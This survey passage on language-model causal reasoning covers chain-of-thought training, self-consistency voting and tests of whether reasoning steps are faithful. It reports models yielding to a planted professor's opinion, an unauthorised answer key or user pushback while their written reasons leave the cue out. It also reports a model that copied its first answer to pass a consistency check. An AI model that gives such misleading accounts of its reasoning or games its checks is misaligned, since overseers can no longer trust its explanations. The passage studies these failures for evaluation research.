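Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The first learned from questions and answers alone, and the second from examples that also included reasoning steps. For the third, they gradually stopped training the model to reproduce the steps, starting with the earliest words, so that it might reason internally. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test questions for each part.

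| Part | No extra training | Answers only | Explicit steps | Steps phased out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 52.9% | 52.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| Chain | 61.2% | 63.9% | 69.0% | 75.7% |
| Collider | 62.9% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 84.9% |

Training on answers alone hardly improved accuracy. Compared with that, adding explicit steps raised accuracy by 36.8 points on confounders, 20.1 on colliders and 5.1 on chains. Phasing out the steps worked about as well on confounders and colliders, and better on chains.

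The large gains come from training, so they don't show how much a prompt would help. The training steps also contain information that the answers alone don't. For a confounder, they include the facts that there is no causal path from the first event to the second and that adjusting for the third blocks the backdoor path. The model therefore learned which causal structure applied to each set of events. This extra information may explain much of the improvement, whether or not the model needs to write the steps during the test.

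The steps also made the models easier to distract. Irrelevant text before the reasoning in the training examples lowered accuracy by an average of 16.1 points with explicit steps and 9.2 points with steps phased out. On chains, the explicit-step model's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 54.7%, well below what it would have scored if trained on clean answers alone.

CausalFlip prevents a model from succeeding by matching questions to its training examples, but not by recalling causal facts. The question about umbrellas doesn't include a causal graph, so a model has to supply the fact that monsoons affect umbrella sales, which may have appeared many times in its pretraining data. The benchmark is therefore a stronger test of whether models confuse similar questions than of whether they can discover unfamiliar causes.

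### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Wang and colleagues graded only the final yes-or-no answer, so a model could describe the wrong causal structure in its reasoning steps and still receive full credit, as in some of the CLadder examples.

A correct answer to a causal question is weak evidence of which causal graph the model used. Three variables can form 25 causal graphs without cycles, and 8 of them have an arrow from A to C. Suppose the correct graph has arrows from A to C and from B to C, and the question is whether A directly causes C. A model using any of those 8 graphs would correctly answer yes, but 7 of the 8 are wrong. If the correct answer were no, a model could reach it from any of the other 17 graphs.

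The reverse can happen too. Sgouritsa and colleagues describe a case in which a model using PC-SubQ, their eight-question method, produced the right graph but the wrong final answer because it confused a directed link with an undirected one. They scored only the final answers, but argue that these should still reflect the quality of the graphs because Corr2Cause includes questions about every pair of variables. That is reasonable when a model answers nearly all the questions about a graph correctly, but a single correct answer is much weaker evidence that the graph is right.

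Hoang and Hasan (2026), in *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, directly asked models for the intermediate links between cause and effect. The models answered questions about photographs of everyday scenes, such as what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach. In one test, the model had to write a chain such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple" and then explain its answer in ordinary text. In a separate test, it gave only the explanation.

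GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the chains and the explanations from 0 to 10. The table gives the average scores for counterfactual questions on 500 images.

| Model | Explanation alone | Explanation after chain | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 5.30 | 1.37 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.99 | 6.76 | 4.28 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
| InternVL2 | 7.12 | 7.20 | 2.51 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 7.06 | 5.84 | 0.75 |
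| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 4.91 | 2.05 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 4.68 | 6.81 | 1.60 |

Most of the models wrote good explanations but poor chains of thought. Asking for a chain first lowered the quality of the explanation in six of the eight models. The clearest exception was LLaVA-CoT, which its developers had trained to write a chain of thought.

Hoang and Hasan define the abstraction gap as a model's score for the explanation alone minus its score for the chain, divided by its score for the explanation. The gap is 0 when the two scores are equal and 1 when the chain scores 0. The average gap was 0.03 for LLaVA-NeXT and between 0.50 and 0.92 for the other seven models.

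Some low scores may reflect trouble with the requested format. CogVLM2 wrote ordinary text without a chain in 81% of the responses that Hoang and Hasan classified, and LLaVA-RLHF left 76% blank. Replacing the arrows with commas did not help MiniGPT-4 or mPLUG-Owl2, so the arrows were not the cause of their trouble. However, Qwen-VL-Chat could identify many of the links after writing the explanation. Its gap fell from 0.50 to 0.14 when the experimenters asked for the explanation before the chain.

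The chain score is better understood as a measure of how accurately a model can state the links, although Hoang and Hasan describe it as a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense requires a chain to match what produced the model's answer, but the graders judged only whether each chain was a sound account of the scene.

They then trained five of the models on 45,000 examples. For two of the five, they compared training on examples with and without chains, and found no significant difference. MiniGPT-4's chain score on counterfactual questions fell from 2.05 before training to 0.54 with chains and 0.53 without them. LLaVA-NeXT's fell from 7.61 to 7.28 with chains and 7.29 without them.

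That comparison involved one model that could already write good chains and one that got worse with either kind of training. Qwen-VL-Chat improved from 4.28 to 6.47 after training with chains, and LLaVA-CoT from 1.60 to 3.70, but neither was compared with a version trained without chains. The evidence is too narrow to show that training on chains never helps.

The gap is also nearly absent in at least one newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 8.60 for text and 8.46 for chains on questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Qwen3-VL still had a moderate gap, averaging 7.80 for text and 5.74 for chains.

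### Finding the cause in logs

An engineer whose website has crashed has to find the cause in a large amount of data, most of it unrelated to the failure, without a list of possible answers. Software engineers call this root-cause analysis.

OpenRCA, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, tests language models on 335 failures from three large software systems. The records amount to more than 68 gigabytes and include logs, regular measurements such as memory use, and traces that follow individual requests through the system. Typically, the model receives a period in which a failure occurred and must identify some combination of the time it began, the component responsible and the reason. It has to get every requested item right.

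The best result was 38 of the 335 failures (11.3%), from Claude 3.5 Sonnet working as an agent that could write and run Python code to search the records. A model that guesses a time, a component and a reason will almost never get all three right, so this score is not comparable with one near 50% on yes-or-no questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried prompts that contained a sample of the measurements, and the agent did better than those prompts. But the agent could also choose which records to read, so its advantage can't be attributed to written reasoning alone. To measure the effect of written reasoning, researchers would have to give the same model the same records and ask for the cause with and without a chain of thought.

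OpenRCA grades whether a model identifies the origin of a failure, but not whether it correctly explains how the failure spread to other components. A model could name the right database and the right fault but give a false account of how the fault brought down the checkout page.

Failures can also begin in multi-agent systems, where several language models divide up a task. One might search for information while another writes code. When the task fails, a developer has to find out which agent made the decisive mistake and when. In the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could do this from the logs of 127 such systems.

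Human annotators labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. This definition is a version of the "but for" test. The labels depend on the annotators' judgement of what would have happened, and a long log may contain several mistakes that plausibly qualify.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the log. They gave the model the whole log at once, showed it one step at a time and asked after each whether the decisive mistake had occurred, or repeatedly divided the log in half and asked which half contained the mistake. The second method is step-by-step only in how the model receives the log, so the comparison is not between direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting.

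The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred. Models were generally better at identifying the agent when they saw the whole log, and better at finding the mistake when they read the log one step at a time. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not accurate enough for practical use either. Both benchmarks used models that are now old, and newer ones may do considerably better.

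The difference between 53.5% and 14.2% matters to the developer who has to fix the system. If she learns only that the code-writing agent was responsible, she may still have to read everything it wrote to find the line that caused the failure.

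## Whether the same question gets the same explanation

Suppose the engineers ask a language model ten times why their website failed. Seven answers attribute the failure to the update and three to the hosting company. If the failure had a single cause, at least three of those answers are wrong.

Repeating a question is only one way to check whether a model's explanations are consistent.

| Consistency | What the engineers change | What a consistent model does |
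|---|---|---|
| Across samples | Nothing. They run the same prompt again. | Names the same cause |
| Across rewordings | "Why did the site fail?" becomes "What brought the site down?" | Names the same cause |
| Across order | They paste the hosting company's log before the update log. | Names the same cause |
| With its own implications | They ask whether the site would have stayed up without the update. | Says yes, if it blamed the update |

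### Taking the majority of several chains

In March 2022, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used agreement across samples to raise accuracy. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Give the model a chain-of-thought prompt and sample several responses, with enough randomness for the chains to differ.
2. Keep the final answer from each response and discard the steps.
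3. Return the most common answer.

If a₁ to a_m are the sampled answers, the method returns the answer a with the largest count:

argmax_a Σ_i 1(a_i = a)

The term 1(a_i = a) equals 1 when sample i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise. The share of samples that give an answer y estimates p(y | x), the total probability of that answer over all the chains the model might write. Voting therefore estimates which answer has the highest total probability, and that answer may differ from the one at the end of any single chain.

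PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% with a single chain to 74.4% with 40 samples. Accuracy on commonsense questions rose less, from 75.3% to 81.6% on one set and from 79.0% to 80.7% on another.

The arithmetic is simplest for five samples and a yes-or-no question. The majority is right when at least three samples are right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of this is:

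10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the vote is right about 84% of the time. For a model that is right 40% of the time, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, and accuracy falls to about 32%. With 25 samples, the first model would reach about 98% and the second would drop to about 15%, because voting favours whichever answer the model is more likely to give.

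When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose a crowd of shoppers crashed the site, and the model's answer is the crowd in 40% of runs. If the other 60% are split evenly among the update, the hosting company and the database, the crowd will win a large enough vote, but if the answer in all of them is the update, the update will win.

### When the samples share a mistake

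The 84% figure assumes that the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question. The model could instead be right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, which also averages 70%. A vote of five would then be right on about 99% of the first group and 32% of the second, or 72% overall. As the number of samples grows, accuracy would approach 60%, which is lower than the 70% from asking once.

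*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for majority votes. Let S stand for everything the samples have in common, and p(S) for the probability that one sample is right given S. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. For the engineers, S includes the logs, the wording of the prompt and the model's training. If the sale isn't in the logs, ten chains may all give the update as the cause.

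Another way to express the problem is to calculate how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses this formula, where N is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3, eight samples give about as much information as 2.6 independent ones, and adding more samples can't raise that figure above 3.3. The paper describes trying to make the errors on competition mathematics less alike by giving each sample a different strategy, such as working backwards, but this didn't help. Voting also did little for CausalCoT, where taking the majority answer of ten chains only returned GPT-4o to the score it had without a special prompt.

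*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote of 64 samples with a single sample on GPQA Diamond. Althoubi (2026) reports in a later paper, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for one small model and 65.7% for another. These are shares of problems, so they don't measure how much the average score changed.

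Some models' answers hardly vary between runs. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters, and Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Running the models five times instead of once left the error about the same for the group they represented worst.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer a self-consistent error if the model repeats it in all 15 extra samples. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer other errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A standard detector that treats disagreement between samples as a warning sign did no better than guessing on these errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a wrong answer a worse score than a right one 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied, but only 46% of the time when they were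 self-consistent, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking a different model may help catch errors that one model repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

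The 9.6% and 87% are less contradictory than they look. The 87% covers only models that had already failed, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong options. The 9.6% includes questions that the larger Llama model may have answered correctly.

### How written reasoning affects agreement

Chain-of-thought prompting could make a model give the same answer more often when asked the same question repeatedly, or it could make such agreement a better sign that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 graduate students had collected for a course. The table shows the results for GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options.

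| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Majority right | Majority wrong when at least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, question alone | 80% | 52% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 79% | 58% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, question alone | 89% | 48% | 48% |

Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Step-by-step prompting barely changed agreement for GPT-4.1 mini but raised accuracy, so the answers on which the samples agreed were right more often. However, agreement became only a marginally better signal of correctness, and the students wrote their own prompts, which may have differed in other ways.

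GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model but no more accurate than its smaller version. When at least 80% of its samples agreed on an answer, that answer was wrong almost half the time.

Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, this probability is:

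C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six runs give the wrong cause for a crash. Three give the hosting company as the cause, two the database and one a cable. The probability that two of these runs, picked at random, give the same cause is (6 + 2 + 0)/30, or about 27%.

Turning on reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of mathematics and exam questions. For the smaller model, it rose from 38% to 51% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond. But reasoning also reduced errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

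These effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, taking eight samples instead of one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether reasoning was on or off. A reasoning model may therefore be wrong less often, but its wrong answers are more likely to match. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes with signs of confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset was significantly better than an ordinary majority vote.

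### Voting on free-text explanations

A majority vote requires answers that a program can match. One explanation may give the cause as "the new checkout code" and another as "this afternoon's deployment", and a simple count would treat them as different causes.

Instead of counting votes, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the one most consistent with the rest. With eight responses from PaLM 2-L, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.4% for ordinary voting and 85.7% for a single response. On TruthfulQA, a set of free-text questions, it raised PaLM 2-L's truthfulness score from 62.1% to 67.7% and GPT-3.5's from 79.8% to 82.5%.

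Shuffling the responses made little difference, but using 16 responses instead of eight lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have trouble with the longer prompt or may miscount.

Later methods compare numerical representations of the responses instead. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) add trained tokens that summarise each response, then select the response whose meaning is most consistent with the others. Their method did better on average than ordinary voting and universal self-consistency across 11 benchmarks, and added at most 0.9% to the running time. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar method that kept improving with more samples in tests where universal self-consistency levelled off or got worse.

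Comparing causal explanations by similarity of meaning is risky. Two accounts of the crash might mention the same site, hour and logs but blame different components. The engineers could avoid this by having the model end each response with the name of one component from a fixed list, then counting how often each component is named.

### Agreeing on the cause but not the links

Self-consistency discards the steps, so the majority answer can name a cause even when the runs explain it differently. Suppose ten runs all identify the update as the cause. In five, the update used up the database connections; in three, it filled the server's memory; and in two, it slowed down the payment service. By Althoubi's formula, two randomly chosen chains have only about a 31% chance of describing the same mechanism. An engineer who saw one run would know to remove the update but might repair the wrong part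 of it.

A cause may lead to the same effect by many plausible routes. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models to write every causal chain they could between the two events in each of 276 pairs, taken from online debates about climate change. OpenAI's o1 averaged about nine chains per pair, and Mistral Nemo about four. Most models averaged four or five links per chain.

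The prompt asked for several chains, so this variety is not an error, but it shows how much choice a model has when it writes only one. Asking the model to check its own links would rule out few chains, because the models usually labeled the links causal when Allein and colleagues asked about each one. Human judges also found the chains coherent. The engineers could instead count how many runs include each link, then check the logs to see whether the database ran out of connections.

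### Double counterfactual consistency

An explanation also has implications for cases it doesn't mention. If the update crashed the site by using up the database connections, the site should have stayed up without the update. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to altered questions. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, people's predictions were right about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a second language model to make the predictions.

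Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, devised a test that needs no human predictions or correct answers. They call it double counterfactual consistency. One of their examples, with Microsoft's Phi-4, shows the steps:

1. The model answers the original question. A shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. Phi-4 calculates that 25 are OLED.
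2. The model invents an intervention and answers the changed question. If a promotion sells five more smart TVs and the total stays at 40, then 20 are OLED.
3. The model writes a second intervention to undo the first, and answers again. Phi-4 cancels the promotion and gets 25.

A model's score is the share of questions for which its first and third answers match.

Phi-4 failed on a question about a collection of toys. It correctly calculated that 14 of the 62 toys were bouncy balls, and that there would be 22 bouncy balls if the total were 70. To undo the change, it should only have restored the total to 62, but it also removed two stuffed animals and got 16 instead of 14.

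Lin and colleagues tested six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families on GSM8K, the MATH set of competition problems, and CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short Python functions. On GSM8K, most models scored higher on accuracy than on double counterfactual consistency, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had memorised problems. On CruxEval, the models generally scored higher on consistency than on accuracy.

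The test can also serve as a filter. The model repeats all three steps until the first and third answers match, which took an average of 3.97 attempts. The effect on accuracy, which the paper gives only in charts, depended on the task:

- On GSM8K problems with an added condition, the filter substantially improved accuracy.
- On GSM8K problems with irrelevant information, it also helped, except that the worked examples in the prompt hurt the Qwen models. They improved when the prompt gave only instructions.
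- On altered CruxEval problems, the Llama models improved and the others tended to get worse.
- On standard GSM8K, there was little or no gain over a prompt with two worked examples.

These comparisons used models that answered once. Four attempts with three answers each use roughly as much computation as a majority vote over 12 samples. Without a comparison with such a vote, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the counterfactuals.

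A model can also pass the test without reasoning about the interventions. If Phi-4 had ignored both and answered 25 three times, the result would still have been 1, because nobody checks the middle answer. The model can copy its first answer because all three steps are in one response. One Llama model did this after training that rewarded matching answers. Its reasoning in the third step called for a random number, but it repeated its first answer of 55, which was wrong.

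*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that answers taken at different stages of one chain share most of their earlier reasoning, so their agreement shows only that the answer did not change within that chain. Lin and colleagues suggest running the three steps as separate prompts when copying is a concern, though this costs more.

These tasks involve calculations, not the causes of real events. A model that wrongly names the update as the cause could still pass the test by describing the site without the update, adding it back, and naming it as the cause again.

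### Rewording and reordering

On causal tasks, the evidence that written steps help is stronger for unfamiliar names and distracting text than for rewording. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models 11 questions about an effect with two independent causes. The prompts didn't say how common or how strong the causes were, so the questions had no correct numerical answers, but the experimenters could measure whether a model's answers were consistent with one another.

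They did this by fitting a simple formula to each model's judgements:

P(E = 1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when its cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The causes have strengths m₁ and m₂, and b is the probability that the effect occurs without either. If b is 0.1 and both strengths are 0.8, the probability of the effect is 10% with neither cause, 82% with one and about 96% with both.

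Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to ten of a model's judgements and used it to predict the eleventh. Chain-of-thought prompting generally made these predictions more accurate, especially when the prompt contained irrelevant text. Irrelevant text also weakened explaining away, in which learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely. For example, learning that a huge crowd visited the site should make the engineers less suspicious of the update. Chain-of-thought prompting largely restored this pattern.

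The models were often coherent because their answers stuck closely to the causes in the prompt. People allowed more for unmentioned causes, which would help in the website example because the sale isn't in the logs.

Rewording can change causal answers considerably. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the same options for different paraphrases of a sentence. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except one, which was above 0.7. In *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (2025), putting the effect before the cause significantly lowered some models' performance, especially when the text only implied the causal relationship.

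There seems to be little direct evidence on whether chain-of-thought prompting reduces these problems, and results from robotics are discouraging. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score how well it follows an instruction. Turning on reasoning made the scores less sensitive to the instruction's wording for GPT-5.1, but more sensitive for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen3 model.

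The wording of the reasoning instruction also matters. *From Canonical to Complex* (2025) tested 17 prompts on thermodynamics questions, and average accuracy varied from 36% to 54%, more than chance variation between runs would explain. Very short prompts did about as well as several that prescribed a structure for the reasoning.

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can itself make a model's answers match across samples. In a control experiment by Ding, changing the order lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. The original answers had matched partly because the model tended to choose options by their position in the list, so running the same prompt more times would have made the answer look more certain than it was.

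### When agreement is evidence of accuracy

Agreement among a model's samples is evidence of accuracy only if its samples agree more often when the answer is right than when it is wrong. In Ding's data, this was true of GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought prompting. Its majority answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 48% and 52%, so agreement was very weak evidence of accuracy.

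Disagreement between runs is more reliable evidence than agreement. If a question has one right answer and no answer appears in more than 60% of runs, then at least 40% of the runs are wrong. The engineers can draw this conclusion without knowing the real cause.

Agreement means more when it persists after a change that could have exposed a mistake. If the engineer deletes her remark about the update, reverses the order of the logs and asks a second model, and the answer is still the update, her remark and the order of the logs probably didn't cause that answer. But if every version of the prompt leaves out the sale, all the answers may be wrong for the same reason, and she will need more information about the website to find out.

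## Whether models mention what swayed their answers

The engineer can delete her remark about the update and ask again to find out whether the remark determined the model's answer. Colleagues who see only the model's steps won't learn of the remark's influence unless the steps mention it.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind the model's answer and correctly describes how they relate to one another. A revised version of their paper divides this definition into four conditions.

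| Condition | What it requires | Steps that fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer. | The steps state that memory use was normal, but the model would give the same answer if they stated the opposite. |
| Causal dependence | The answer results from the steps. | The timeline is correct, but the engineer's remark had already settled the answer. |
| Completeness | The steps disclose every critical factor. | The timeline and the remark both affected the answer, and the steps mention only the timeline. |
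| Soundness | The steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. | The steps blame the update only because it came before the failure. |

Barez and colleagues consider an explanation complete if it gives an idealised account that includes the important causes, much as Strevens's account of the broken window does. The model does not have to put every internal calculation into words.

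Their position on soundness is less clear. They write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement fits better with Camburu's definition, which does not consider correctness.

Researchers can test relevance and dependence by editing the chain, as in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They usually test completeness by changing the prompt.

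### The planted-cue test

To find out whether a model's steps omit something important, experimenters need to know at least one factor that influenced the answer. In a planted-cue test, they add that factor to the prompt themselves. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
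2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Have a second model judge whether the steps describe the cue's influence.

The result is the share of switched answers for which the steps credit the cue.

Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answered "Mississippian" when asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. It switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt attributed that answer to a professor. In one response, the model wrote that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it wrote that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and didn't mention the professor. Only the first response credits the professor's opinion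 for the answer. Under the judge's instructions, reasoning that merely repeated the opinion did not count as crediting it either.

Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time even without a cue, while their cues typically switched 10% to 30% of a reasoning model's answers. A few of the switched answers would therefore have changed anyway, and in those cases, steps that don't mention the cue aren't leaving out an influence on the answer.

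Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in May 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons that never mentioned the arrangement. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes the causal judgement stories.

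In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adds that the chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that an explanation includes everything important.

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with seven others. The table shows how often the steps credited four of their cues.

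| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside one option | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart, acknowledged the professor's influence only 7% of the time. But reasoning models did little better than the others on the last cue in the table, in which a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" When the models then changed their answers, they all mentioned the user's objection close to 0% of the time. An engineer who objects to a diagnosis in this way may get a new one, with new reasons that don't mention her objection.

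Chua and Evans suggest that differences in training explain part of the gap. Developers often trained older models with a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the steps, whereas R1's rewards depended mainly on the final answer. Chua and Evans tested whether a reward model might discourage mentioning a cue by having GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that reached the same answer, only one of which credited the cue. GPT-4o gave the higher rating to the response that didn't credit the cue in 63% to 71% of untied pairs, depending on which model had written them. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for reward models that Chua and Evans could not access.

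Telling non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors in their steps did not make them credit the cues significantly more often.

### How the cue and the judge affect the result

In early 2026, Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available parameters, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share of switched answers that credited the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate had little to do with model size. For example, it was 56.3% for QwQ-32B and 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters.

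In Young's study, DeepSeek R1 credited the cue 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the 39% that Yanda Chen and colleagues found. The higher rate does not show that R1 improved, because Young's cues were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the company serving R1 may have updated the model.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined how much the choice of judge matters by classifying the same 10,276 switched answers in different ways. One method counts the cue as credited if the steps contain certain keywords, such as a reference to the professor, and has three language models vote on the rest. The other has Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the cue was a reason for the answer.

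| Cue | Switched answers | Keywords, then a vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the model supposedly gave before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
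| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The two methods differed most on the professor's opinion. In 883 cases, the first method counted the cue as credited and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. Most of these steps probably mentioned the professor without making clear that the opinion decided the answer. Such a mention might make a reader suspicious, but it does not explain the answer.

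The models' ranking also depended on the judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by keywords and votes but seventh according to Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young also reports a rate of 74.4% for keywords alone, although the keyword figures for the separate cues average about 82%. Comparing rates from two studies is therefore a poor way to compare models unless both studies used the same cues and the same judge.

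Models' low rate of mentioning an answer they supposedly gave before may be partly due to chance. About 11% of answers switched to the option suggested by that cue, compared with 54% for the unauthorised answer key. If 1% of answers would have switched to the cued option anyway, chance accounts for about 60 of the 650 switches.

The cues in these tests pointed to wrong answers, and models may treat helpful hints differently. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2%. If the update did crash the site, the engineer's remark was a helpful hint, so the high rates in the table may not apply.

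It also matters which part of the response the engineer reads, because the final response usually leaves out the cue. Using a rough keyword search, Young found that the chain of thought mentioned the cue in about 87.5% of cases and the final response in about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, so the final response could omit the cue simply because it was short.

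### Whether leaving out a cue makes the steps unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object that a planted-cue test counts incomplete steps as unfaithful. A transformer computes many things in parallel, and a few sentences can't describe all of them. Steps that leave out the cue may still accurately describe other parts of the process.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. When a cue changed a model's answer, the written steps didn't mention the cue at least 80% of the time. Many of the same chains counted as faithful under other tests, which alter the chain or make the model unlearn a step.

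They then sampled each question 128 times to see whether the cue would turn up in some of the chains. Suppose n of the samples switch to the cued answer and c of those mention the cue. The probability that at least one of k chains drawn from the n mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the cue was the professor's opinion, this probability reached nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. When the cue was the black squares or an answer key in the metadata, taking more samples barely raised it for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor cue is incompleteness.

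The rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives a higher probability for a larger k whenever some chains mention the cue and others don't. If 10 of 100 switched answers mention it, the probability is 10% for one chain and about 84% for 16. The higher figure shows that the model can mention the professor, but an engineer who runs her prompt once still has a 90% chance of getting steps that don't.

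Their other argument uses mediation analysis, which separates the effect a cue has through the written steps from the effect it has directly. Let x be the original question and x_h the same question with the cue. The model writes the chain c for the first and c_h for the second, and p_h is the probability it gives to the cued answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

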